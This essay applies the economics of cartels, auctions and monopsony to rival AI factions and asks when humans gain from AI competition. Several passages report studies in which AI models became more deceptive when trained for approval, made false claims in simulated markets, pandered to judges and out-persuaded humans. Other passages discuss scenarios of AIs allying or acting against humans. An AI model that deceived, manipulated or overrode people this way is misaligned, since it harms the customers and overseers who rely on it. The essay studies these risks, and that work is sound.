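# Rival AI systems as firms: humans as customers, suppliers and bystanders

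## Rival AI systems as firms: the comparison and its economics

Several powerful AI systems may one day coexist, each pursuing goals that people did not fully choose. The economics of firms suggests one answer to whether humans should want rival systems to compete or to agree with one another. Buyers usually gain when sellers compete and lose when sellers collude, and workers gain when employers bid against each other. By analogy, humans might be safer among several rival AIs than under a single one, or under several that act together. Economists, computer scientists and at least one novelist have taken an interest in this idea.

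Economists were late to compare rival AI systems to firms. Tucker (2024) recalls in *How does competition policy need to change* that economists long thought they had nothing useful to say about machines that might threaten human dominance. When they write about AI, they usually mean a technology that firms buy to make prediction cheaper. In the comparison with firms, the AI system takes the firm's place and sells, hires and bargains on its own account. Nobody has yet observed competition over people between AI systems too strong for humans to check, so most of the arguments are theoretical. The evidence that bears on them comes from human markets, extortion, and experiments in which much weaker AI agents trade.

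### Factions, third parties and two kinds of rivalry

An *AI faction* is one or more AI systems that act toward a common goal and compete with other such groups. Because a shared goal defines a faction, there may be far fewer factions than machines. Developers can copy software almost for free, and a million copies of one model might form one faction. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic treatment of bargaining between humans and AI, notes that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. An AI's "goal" here implies nothing about an inner life. Mohseni's analysis requires only goal-directed behavior and the possibility that the goals differ from those the developers intended.

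A *third party* is anyone the rivalry affects who belongs to neither faction. Most third parties are humans, such as a shopper who chooses between two AI-run stores or a farmer who relies on a river that both stores' data centers drain.

In economics, *competition* means trying to win people over with better terms, such as a lower price or a higher wage. Two factions that sabotage each other's power supply are also rivals, but the economic case for competition does not cover them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases. It uses *conflict* for any outcome among parties with partly clashing goals in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse, including wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. It treats markets as a setting where people want AI agents to compete, and where cooperation among the agents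 is the failure.

The distinction complicates the opening question, because a single agreement can do both things. Two factions might agree to stop sabotaging each other and to stop undercutting each other's prices. Someone who lives beside a data center and also buys from its owner would be safer but would lose the benefit of price competition.

### What a cartel costs its buyers

A trader's *surplus* from a deal is the difference between what the traded item is worth to them and the price they pay or accept. *Collusion* occurs when rivals each limit how hard they compete because the others would retaliate against cheating. A *cartel* is a group of rivals that colludes, by explicit agreement or tacitly. Usual definitions of collusion also include secrecy, as Hammond and colleagues point out, but the harm to buyers does not depend on secrecy.

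Suppose several factions sell the same service, say an hour of medical advice from a machine. Let the price at which they can sell a given quantity be

price = 100 − quantity.

The buyer who values the service most would pay almost 100 for an hour, the next a little less, and so on down to people who would pay nothing. To sell 30 hours, the sellers must lower the price to 70. Each hour costs them 20 to supply.

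Under competition, a seller that charges 50 loses its buyers to one that charges 49, which loses them to one that charges 48. The undercutting stops at 20, because any sale below that makes a loss. At that price, buyers purchase 80 hours. The buyer willing to pay the most gains about 80, the last buyer gains nothing, and the gains in between decline evenly, so buyers' surplus is the area of a triangle: ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. The sellers cover their costs but make no profit.

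Now let the sellers form a cartel, and assume that its members can keep one another from undercutting. Together they choose the quantity that maximizes joint profit, which is the margin times the quantity:

(100 − quantity − 20) × quantity.

Profit is highest at 40 hours and a price of 60, where it is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Selling 39 or 41 hours would give a profit of 1,599. Buyers' surplus shrinks to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

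| | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Hours sold | 80 | 40 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Total gain | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Buyers lose 2,400, of which 1,600 goes to the cartel and 800 is lost altogether. The 800 is what people like the patient who values an hour at 50 gain under competition, when she pays 20 and gains 30. At a price of 60 she does without, and the cartel earns nothing from her, although it could have served her for 20.

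The sizes of these effects depend on the assumptions of a straight-line demand curve and identical sellers, but their direction depends much less on them. Tucker lists further reasons why buyers do better, other things equal, when more firms compete: each firm tries to outdo the others on quality, more firms cater to more tastes, and rivals copy and improve on one another's inventions.

The table covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out any *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. If every hour of advice requires power from a plant that pollutes a river, the competitive market pollutes the river twice as much as the cartel, which sells half as many hours. A villager downstream who never buys medical advice has good reason to prefer the cartel. The textbook judgment of cartels takes the buyer's point of view, so whether it applies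 to humans among rival AIs depends on whether those humans are customers, suppliers or bystanders.

### Customers, suppliers and bystanders

Whether a human is a customer, supplier or bystander depends on what a faction loses if that person walks away. A *customer* takes away revenue or allegiance. Allegiance matters because a faction might want votes, legal permissions or willingness to follow its advice, as well as money. A *supplier* takes away an input, such as labor, land or electricity, and a *bystander* takes away nothing.

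One person can be a faction's customer, supplier and bystander at once. A woman might pay a faction for medical advice, work in its warehouse, and live downwind of its power station. If she cancels her subscription, the faction loses her fee, and if she quits, it loses her labor. If she moves away to escape the smoke, it loses nothing, and the smoke continues. A rival faction's arrival might lower her fee and raise her wage, but also add a second power station next to the first.

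The kind of loss an AI would suffer without humans determines their position, and the size of that loss determines how much bargaining strength they have. Mohseni's model makes this precise for suppliers. An AI that does not care about humans produces some output with human cooperation and a fraction of that output without it, and the fraction measures its independence. In an illustrative case, output is 100 with human help and 90 without. Several such AIs bid for human cooperation by offering humans a share of resources, and only one can win. A winner that gives humans a tenth of its resources keeps 90, the same as it would have had by losing. A winner that gives them 11 percent keeps 89 and would have been better off losing. Competition therefore pushes the offer up to a tenth, and humans receive the whole value of their cooperation.

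Even at its best, the hopeful analogy has a limit. Rivalry among AIs can raise the price of what humans supply, but it cannot make an AI need it. Once an AI can produce 100 without human help, no bidder will pay for that help, however many bidders there are. By the walk-away test, the suppliers have then become bystanders. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AI systems come to need humans less as they grow more capable. The paper allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

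A second result in Mohseni's paper is that if the AI can buy the input it needs from any of several identical groups of humans, those groups bid against each other until each receives only its *outside option*, meaning what it would get if it refused the deal, however badly the AI needs the input. The faction could replace one warehouse worker who quits in a morning, but the building would close if all the warehouse workers quit together. Mohseni's example of suppliers who avoid this is a coalition that controls the input jointly. In ordinary markets, the ability to switch also protects customers. Tucker calls substitution the key question for any industry that AI changes, because customers who can easily switch keep a firm from exploiting them.

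The test leaves out one source of strength, the power to do damage. Someone who neither buys from a faction nor supplies it counts as a bystander, but the faction would be unwise to ignore him if he could cut its main power cable. Mohseni's model includes this power as the loss humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails. It can protect humans even from an AI that needs nothing from them, provided the loss is large relative to what the AI can produce. That protection dwindles unless human power to do damage grows as fast as AI capability. Mohseni also declines to call such a relationship mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if the humans were not there.

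### The hopeful argument in four premises

The case for expecting rivalry among AIs to protect humans, as competition among firms protects buyers, needs four things to be true:

1. Factions want something from humans.
2. Humans can choose between factions.
3. Factions cannot easily collude.
4. Factions respect the choice and do not override it by force.

If all four premises hold, people leave a faction that treats them badly and take what they offer to a rival. Each faction then has to offer terms about as good as its rivals', however little it cares about human welfare. Thompson's 2025 paper, revised in June 2026, gives an explicit economic version of the argument, in which the chance that humans will flee to a rival limits how much a very strong AI takes from them. The following sections examine each premise in turn.

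Other versions of the comparison draw less on price theory. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023), in *can dumb apes plan for future ai*, takes as his models markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where he says rivalry under rules has worked "imperfectly but better than any other method". His essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* adds that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that lie or cheat, so people should set them to compete and to inform on each other. Humans would benefit mainly by getting honest information about what the AIs are doing.

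In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove theorems supporting a similar hope, with the human as customer. A user must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact, and several AIs know more than she does. Each AI has its own preferences about what she chooses. The central assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' preferences comes close to hers, even if no single AI's preferences do. For example, a doctor might consult several diagnostic AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every AI prefers good treatment, other things equal, but is also biased toward its sponsor's drug. Each bias favors one company at the others' expense, so the biases cancel in the average, leaving the doctor's own aim.

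Under that assumption, the user can do about as well as she would with an AI that shared her aims perfectly. In one version of the result, she consults all the AIs, and the guarantee assumes that a perfectly aligned AI could have led her to the best action. In another, she tests every AI beforehand and then uses only the one that serves her best, and the guarantee doesn't need that assumption. Both results describe an equilibrium, in which no designer could gain by changing its own AI while the others stay as they are.

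The argument depends mostly on the weighted-average assumption, which Collina and colleagues tested. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred rephrasings of the prompt stood in for imperfect AIs. The best mixture of those AIs matched the "human" substantially better than the best single one did. That is encouraging for cases where the AIs err in different directions, as random rephrasings tend to. But if every diagnostic AI favored drugs over surgery, no weighting would remove the bias. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports simulations in which competition reliably helped the user when the assumption held and did not always help when it failed.

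All four premises are built into the set-up, though most are not flagged. The AIs care what the user does, she can consult any of them, and each designer acts alone. The AIs can influence her only by talking, so when she has heard enough she takes whatever action she likes. A theorem with these conditions built in is informative about assistants that compete for subscribers, but much less so about factions that could take what they want.

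Each premise is open to dispute outside such models. The people whose views Mohseni collects disagree about whether factions would want anything from humans. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that because the total amount of AI is limited, most humans might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. But he grants that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

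Humans can choose between factions only if they have real alternatives within reach. Tucker gives the example of airport taxis, where travelers once had little say over the firm or the fare. Uber and Lyft compete harder where both operate, largely because riders and drivers can easily switch between them. A world with one AI faction far ahead of the rest would be more like the old airport taxi market.

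The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers the proposal to play roughly equal AGIs (AI systems with general, human-level abilities) off against one another. It argues that they would ally against humans even though their goals also conflict with each other's. Brin worries that the leading AIs may not be separate individuals, which they must be before they can be rivals, and he wants incentives that make them so.

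Economists have the least reason to examine the premise that factions respect human choices, because in most markets a state backs every sale. Competition also relies on the state. Tucker describes the rules and enforcement that countries use to keep industries competitive, including courts and authorities that can block mergers. Brin endorses a remark that competitive games need "rules and referees", and hopes that politics can supply them for AIs too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) think current law works against this. In their game-theoretic models, humans and AIs with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs legal rights, including rights to make contracts and hold property, so that repeated trade becomes worth more than attack.

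Mohseni objects that such rights sustain trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the arrangement, and that those gains disappear when it no longer needs humans. If this is right, the premise that factions will respect human choices depends on the premise that they want something from humans, and both could fail if an AI stopped needing people.

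## Humans as customers

Customers have power over a faction because they can give a rival what the faction wants. *Patronage* is anything that people can give to one faction and withhold from another: money, allegiance, or permissions such as votes, licenses, grid connections and legal title to land. A faction could want all of these without caring about the people who hold them, but some kinds of patronage would keep their value longer than others.

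Money is useful for almost any goal because it buys computers, electricity and labor. Even a faction that wanted only to prove theorems would want money to pay for more machines. It would keep wanting money from humans as long as they had some to spend and its suppliers still accepted money.

Allegiance is a person's willingness to believe a faction, work for its success or report on its rivals. It matters to a faction while human opinion still influences juries, armies and legislatures. Because developers often train AI systems on human ratings, training might also produce an AI that wants approval for its own sake, and such an AI could value its followers long after it stopped needing them. But it might care more about their ratings than their welfare. In an extension of the bargaining model, Mohseni concludes that when an AI cares about a measurable proxy for human welfare, the alignment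 that matters in bargaining is reduced.

Permissions are legal powers, such as a license that lets a faction operate without the police shutting it down, or title to land that lets it go to court when a rival moves in. These permissions keep their value only as long as courts and police can make others comply, including the rival faction. Two factions that fear each other might therefore want working human courts for longer than either would without a rival.

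### Two bidders for one permission

Suppose a town controls the only spare connection to a power grid, and two factions want it. The connection is worth 100 to faction A and 80 to faction B. The town would accept 10, which is enough to compensate it for the inconvenience.

If the factions bid against each other, B drops out when the price reaches 80, so A wins by paying about 80. If they form a *bidding ring*, a cartel of bidders, B stays out and A pays about 10. The ring saves 70, and A can use part of that to pay B for staying out.

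| | Rival bids | Bidding ring |
|---|---|---|
| Price the town receives | 80 | 10 |
| Town's gain | 70 | 0 |
| Factions' joint gain | 20 | 90 |
| Total gain | 90 | 90 |

The total is the same in both columns because A, which values the connection most, gets it either way. The ring only moves 70 from the town to the factions, whereas the cartel that sold medical advice also wasted some gains by pricing patients out.

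*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) named the general situation in which several parties, called principals, try to influence one person's decision and usually want different things from it. That person is the agent, in the old sense of someone who acts on others' behalf. Examples include a firm that pays taxes to both a state and a federal government, and a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the finance department. If the principals cooperate, the problem reduces to one with a single principal, as it does for the town when the factions form a ring.

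*Common Agency* sets aside bribes and campaign contributions, where the principals have no official power and must bargain. The town's case fits better with another paper from the same year, Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). Each bidder in that model names a price for every decision the decision-maker could take, and the decision-maker picks whichever brings in the most. With two bidders and a decision-maker who is indifferent among the outcomes, the decision-maker receives

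(A's value for its favorite outcome) + (B's value for its favorite outcome) − (the highest value any single outcome has for both together).

For the grid connection, this is 100 + 80 − 100 = 80. The town's own cost of 10 doesn't change the price.

Under the formula, if the connection became worth 500 to A, the town would still get 80, because A only has to outbid B. If B's value fell to 5, the town would get only 10, although two factions still existed. A customer therefore needs a second bidder who wants the same thing nearly as much as the first does.

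The third term in the formula is large when one decision can please both bidders, and then the decision-maker earns little. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, an owner is selling an object that has two halves. A values the first half at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. B values the first half at 5, the second at 6 and the whole at 7. If the owner could sell only the whole, A would pay 7 for it. When the halves are for sale separately, A takes the first and B takes the second. The halves are worth 12 to their buyers, but the owner gets just 3. Bernheim and Whinston write that the decision-maker's payoff "rises with the level of conflict between the bidders". The owner therefore does worse when the bidders want different things, whereas in the theorem by Collina and colleagues it helps the user if the AIs' biases point in different directions. Factions with different aims might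 give more balanced advice but also pay less for permissions.

Bidders can pay in things other than money, and some can do so cheaply. Suppose B can provide medical care that is worth 2 to the townspeople for every 1 it costs B. B could now offer up to 160 worth of care, and it would win by offering slightly more than A's 100, which would cost it about 50. The town would get about 100 instead of 80. If AI systems become very good at producing things people want, this is a reason to expect people's patronage to fetch a good price while it lasts.

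The price of 80 also depends on the bidders having no way to punish the town. In the menu auction, a losing bidder can offer nothing, but it can't charge the town for choosing its rival. In *Common Agency*, every principal can impose charges heavy enough to make the agent give up. Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals in that model, without colluding, together pay only the minimum needed to induce the decision they end up with. For example, if B charged the town 30 for connecting A, A would have to offer 40, and the town would keep 10, the same as under a ring. The town could therefore gain nothing from competition between factions that can tax or threaten it.

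In the menu auction, factions can't form a ring by talk alone. If A offers 10, B has every reason to offer 11, whatever it promised, and Bernheim and Whinston show that the competitive payoffs are the only stable ones when bidders can communicate but can't bind themselves. That result concerns a single auction, whereas real rings meet repeatedly, and some last. Asker, in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, examined more than 1,700 private "knockout" auctions that a ring of stamp dealers used in the 1990s to settle matters among themselves. Sellers and bidders outside the ring both lost money, and their losses were of the same order of magnitude. Insurance Journal (2004) reported settlements of a lawsuit alleging that dealers had rigged stamp auctions for nearly 20 years. The settlements set up a fund of more than $700,000 for the sellers.

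The example also simplifies by treating the town as a single party. The decision might rest with one official who keeps the 80, or with a divided electorate whose members sell their votes separately for much less. Neighbors who breathe the fumes from whatever the connection powers have no say in the auction.

### Where the money comes from

Competition among sellers lets customers buy more with the same money. In the earlier example, someone with 60 to spend can buy three hours of medical advice at the competitive price of 20, but only one at the cartel's price of 60. Someone with nothing to spend gets no advice at either price.

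Human customers' money has to come from wages, land, or capital such as shares and savings. Suppose that factions pay people 1,000 a year in wages and rents, and people spend all of it on what the factions sell. The factions as a group get their money back, so their real gain is a year of labor and the use of the land. A single faction still wants customers, since their money lets it hire workers and buy parts. But if no faction wanted people's labor or land, people could spend only their capital, which would run down unless it kept earning an income. People's position as customers therefore depends on their position as suppliers, and so on whether wages and land rents hold up.

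Governments could also tax the factions and give the money to citizens, who would then be customers without being suppliers. That only works if the factions pay their taxes, so these customers would depend on the state's power over the factions.

The value of a permission depends on how well a faction could manage without it, rather than on income. The grid connection is worth 100 to A because the next best option, perhaps building its own power plant, would leave it 100 worse off. If plants become cheaper, so that the connection is worth only 15 to A and 12 to B, the town gets 12, which is 2 more than its minimum of 10. If the connection is worth 15 to A and 8 to B, B cannot beat the minimum and the town gets 10. If it is worth less than 10 to both, nobody buys it. This assumes that neither faction would seize the connection.

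The town also has to be the only seller. If the next town has an equally good connection, the two will undercut each other until the price nears 10, as interchangeable groups of suppliers do in Mohseni's model.

Any estimate of how quickly self-supply would erode patronage is a guess, and the speed probably differs by type of patronage. A faction might replace a power company within a few years. Replacing a court that its rivals also obey is harder, because the court is useful only if others accept its judgments. If so, the permissions that settle disputes between factions would keep their value longest.

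### Winning customers by deceiving them

A seller can also win customers by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to please an audience makes them more deceptive. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred.

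El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. The first used the winning versions and the reasoning behind them. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. A third model checked new outputs for harmful content such as false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's version to the original model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

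| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content rose in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. For instance, the trained model might claim that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The abstract reports relative changes, which sound larger, and some of the figures it pairs don't match. Its 6.3 percent gain in sales and 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. Llama's 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

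The link between deception and success is also weak. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra buyers. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic traits, false sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. The gains in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons. They saw only the text, though, and never received the product, which might have disappointed them.

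The experiment has no single seller, which is its main gap for comparing rivals with a cartel. A cartel would also profit from persuasive lies. The cartel in the medical-advice example earned 40 on each hour it sold, so it would have gained 40 from exaggeration that sold one more hour. El and Zou's results show that training for an audience's approval can produce deception, and a monopolist could train its models the same way.

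*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents in a competitive business simulation not designed to provoke dishonesty. It classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or when they had just received one. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers deceived buyers about as much under pressure from a price war as from platform fees or debt, which suggests that competition is just one of several pressures that can lead to deception.

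How much AI sellers exaggerate depends heavily on the model. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers in a market repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of real software tools, under instructions that mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. Descriptions became less accurate with all five seller models, but how far their claims went beyond the evidence varied about tenfold. Market pressure was the same for each, so the difference must come from the models.

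Deception can also fail to benefit an AI agent. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, the points that Reddit users give to posts. The three agents that picked the least harmful content took the top three places, and the two that picked the most came last. The paper estimates that nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful picks. The two worst agents had at least a quarter of their picks removed, so the advantage of honesty may depend partly on someone taking down the worst content. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also links honesty to enforcement. It reviews evidence that AI market agents behave worse once honesty costs them money, then looks for penalties to a seller's reputation that a platform could impose.

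### Persuasion that customers cannot check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that customers can protect themselves by being hard to fool. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position, chatted about it with a persuader without knowing whether it was an AI or a human, and then rated the position again.

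AI changed people's opinions more than each group of humans it was compared with. On a 100-point scale, it beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had picked the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Practicing against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their performance. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

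The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

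If talk is this effective, rival factions might compete by persuading people instead of offering better terms. A would have had to pay the town 80 for the grid connection, but it might pay much less if a few thousand conversations could win over the voters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading helps a customer who can cancel next month, but it does little for a town that has already signed a 30-year lease.

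These results may not apply to customers, because the participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is not like choosing a doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists against better-funded opponents. But they add that even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions it will argue for. Factions that supply the advice themselves would have this advantage over all their customers at once.

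### Whether rivals would expose each other

Rivals, however, have a reason to expose each other's lies. If one AI exaggerates the accuracy of its medical advice, a rival can win its patients by proving it, whereas a monopolist faces no such critic. Brin's hope that AIs will inform on one another relies on this motive. None of the conversations in the persuasion experiments included a rival who could object.

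Rivals have less motive to expose each other when they tell the same lie. If A and B both exaggerate, B gains little by exposing A, since A could expose B in return and patients might leave both. B can also gain from accusing A falsely. Exposure therefore protects customers only if they can tell a sound accusation from an unsound one. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study seemed to lack that skill when they heard only one side.

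The closest evidence on whether hearing a second side helps comes from research on *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, much as a lone seller would. In the consultancy condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the AI had to defend an assigned statement and could not concede. The study's result, given in its title, supports the hopeful reply for people who listen to both sides themselves.

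The outlook is less encouraging for people who leave their shopping to an AI assistant. El and Zou consider a possible future in which these assistants read pitches written by other AIs. An assistant much weaker than the sellers may not benefit from their criticism of each other the way a human judge would.

Rivals may also avoid disagreeing with the customer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models whose measured beliefs conflicted with the judge's tended to prefer arguing for the judge's side. Two sellers that did this would both tell a patient that the treatment she already favors is best, and neither would correct the other. In the same experiments, the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns, so a customer's choice could depend partly on which seller she heard last.

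## Humans as suppliers: monopsony and buyer cartels

If AI factions become important buyers of the labor and land that give people their income, they might agree to pay suppliers too little, just as they might agree to overcharge customers.

A *monopsony* is a market with one buyer, and a *buyer cartel* is a group of buyers who act together as if they were one. The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word monopsony in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She credited it to the classicist Bertrand Hallward, who built it from the Greek for "single" and "to buy fish".

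### Why a single buyer hires fewer people

A small employer in a competitive market can hire one more person at the going wage. A monopsonist has to raise its wage to attract one more, because everyone willing to work at the current wage already works for it. If it pays all its workers alike, it has to raise everyone's wage, so the extra worker costs more than their own wage. The monopsonist therefore hires fewer people than competitive employers would, and because it needs to attract fewer people, it can also pay them less.

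Suppose that to attract L workers, buyers of labor must pay a wage of

10 + L.

The most willing person would work for 11, the next for 12, and so on. Each worker's output is worth 70.

When buyers compete, one that pays 60 loses its workers to one that pays 61. The bidding stops at 70 because buyers would lose money at any higher wage. At 70, 60 people take jobs. The most willing worker gains almost 60 and the least willing of those hired gains nothing, so workers' surplus is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800.

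A buyer cartel chooses the number of workers that maximizes its joint profit:

(70 − 10 − L) × L.

Profit is highest at 30 workers and a wage of 40. A thirty-first worker would accept 41, but the cartel would then have to pay the other 30 workers 1 more each, so the extra worker would cost the cartel 71 and produce 70.

| | Competing buyers | Buyer cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 70 | 40 |
| Workers | 60 | 30 |
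| Workers' surplus | 1,800 | 450 |
| Buyers' profit | 0 | 900 |
| Total gain | 1,800 | 1,350 |

Workers lose 1,350. The cartel gets 900 of that, and the other 450 is lost because 30 people no longer do work that was worth more than the pay they would have accepted. Someone who would have worked for 50 and produced 70 stays at home. Customers don't benefit from the low wages either, because half as many workers produce half as much. The example leaves out unions and legal wage floors, which can push a monopsonist's wage back up.

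The example also assumes one wage for everyone. If the cartel knew the lowest wage each person would accept and paid exactly that, it would hire all 60 people and no gains from trade would be lost, but workers' surplus would be zero and the cartel would gain the whole 1,800. Human employers can only guess at these wages, but an AI system that had read a person's messages and bank statements might guess much more accurately.

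A monopsonist can, however, pay more than competing buyers if it is far more productive than they are. If one faction's machines made each worker's output worth 150, that faction acting alone would hire 70 people at a wage of 80, while competing buyers without the machines would still pay 70. The single buyer pays more than they would once a worker's output is worth over 130 to it. Competing buyers with the same machines would pay 150, so the case for rivalry is clearest when the rivals are about as capable as the single faction would have been.

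### How far pay falls below the value of work

Few workers have only one possible employer, but an employer can have some monopsony power even when it has competitors. Caldwell and Naidu (2020) put the share of workers who quit when a firm cuts their pay at between 10 and 20 percent. In a perfectly competitive labor market, nearly all of the firm's workers would leave, because some other firm would always offer them the value of what they produce. Many stay because searching for a job takes effort and because they have their own reasons, such as a short commute.

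Economists usually measure an employer's power by the *elasticity* of its labor supply, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. Writing e for the elasticity, the most profitable wage is

wage = value of a worker's output × e / (e + 1).

At the cartel's wage in the example, e is 4/3, so the wage is 70 × 4/7 = 40. When workers respond more strongly to pay, e is larger and the wage is closer to the full 70.

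Estimates of the gap vary a good deal. In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) used administrative data on manufacturing plants and found that extra labor added, on average, 1.53 times as much to a plant's revenue as the plant paid for it. Workers therefore earned about 65 cents for each extra dollar they generated, compared with 57 cents in the buyer cartel example. They also estimate that employers' power declined from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has risen sharply since.

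Other methods give smaller gaps. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis by Sokolova and Sorensen, which statistically pooled many studies. Among studies that directly measure how the number of workers responds to pay, they found strong signs that some results were more likely to be published than others. After they corrected for this, the studies implied pay about 12 percent below the value of workers' output. Studies that instead estimate how the wage responds to the number of workers had a median elasticity of around 14, which by the formula implies pay only 7 percent below.

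A worker whose output is worth 70 would receive about 46 on the manufacturing estimate, 62 on the corrected one and 65 on the last. Some of the spread may be real, because employers' power differs between groups of workers. The meta-analysis found that employers had more power over women, perhaps because women are more limited in where and when they can look for work.

Economists also dispute the larger estimates. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, notes that they often imply "implausibly large profit margins", though he thinks they might be consistent with plausible margins if elasticities vary with the wage or if firms find it costly to change the size of their workforce. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), in a paper skeptical of using antitrust law against labor monopsony, calls the evidence mixed and direct estimates rare.

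In an early draft of the manufacturing study, Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh found that the concentration of employment in a few firms and their own measure of employers' power had changed differently over the decades, and they warned against using one as a stand-in for the other. The number of AI factions that hire people could be an equally poor guide to what those factions would pay.

### Agreements not to recruit

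All these estimates concern employers that set pay separately. Most of the evidence on employers that collude comes from *no-poach agreements*, in which employers promise not to recruit or hire one another's workers.

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) studies eight firms whose leaders secretly agreed not to recruit one another's workers from at least 2005 to 2009: Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar. A whistleblower prompted a US Department of Justice investigation, which ended the agreements. Gibson used salary reports from Glassdoor, a website where workers post their pay, to compare the eight firms with other technology companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, during and after the agreements. Salaries at the eight firms were about 5 percent lower while the agreements lasted, and the gap had closed by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40 percent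 lower, but the data on them are much less complete.

Gibson's revised paper (2024) estimates that the tech firms' no-poach agreements reduced salaries by 5.6 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the total loss at $3.1 billion or more, about $28,000 per worker over five years. The firms paid $435 million to settle.

The agreements were easy to run because nobody had to fix a schedule of salaries. Managers only had to tell recruiters whom not to contact. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt at Google, and Schmidt promised to fire her within the hour. Most of the workers probably never knew about the agreements. Workers at the eight firms rated their pay lower than workers elsewhere did, but rated senior leadership about the same.

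The 5 percent loss is much smaller than the 43 percent wage cut in the example. But the eight firms agreed only not to recruit from particular rivals (each had about two such agreements on average), and their engineers could still go to Amazon or Microsoft. The figure is better read as the loss a partial cartel caused for workers with unusually good alternatives, nearly a third of whom had advanced degrees.

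Lower-paid workers lost out too. In a franchise, a national brand licenses its name to separately owned local businesses. *Theory and Evidence on Employer Collusion in the Franchise Sector* (Krueger and Ashenfelter, 2018) found no-poach clauses in 58 percent of major chains' contracts. These clauses stopped the owner of one McDonald's from hiring workers from another owner's McDonald's, although a Burger King could hire from either.

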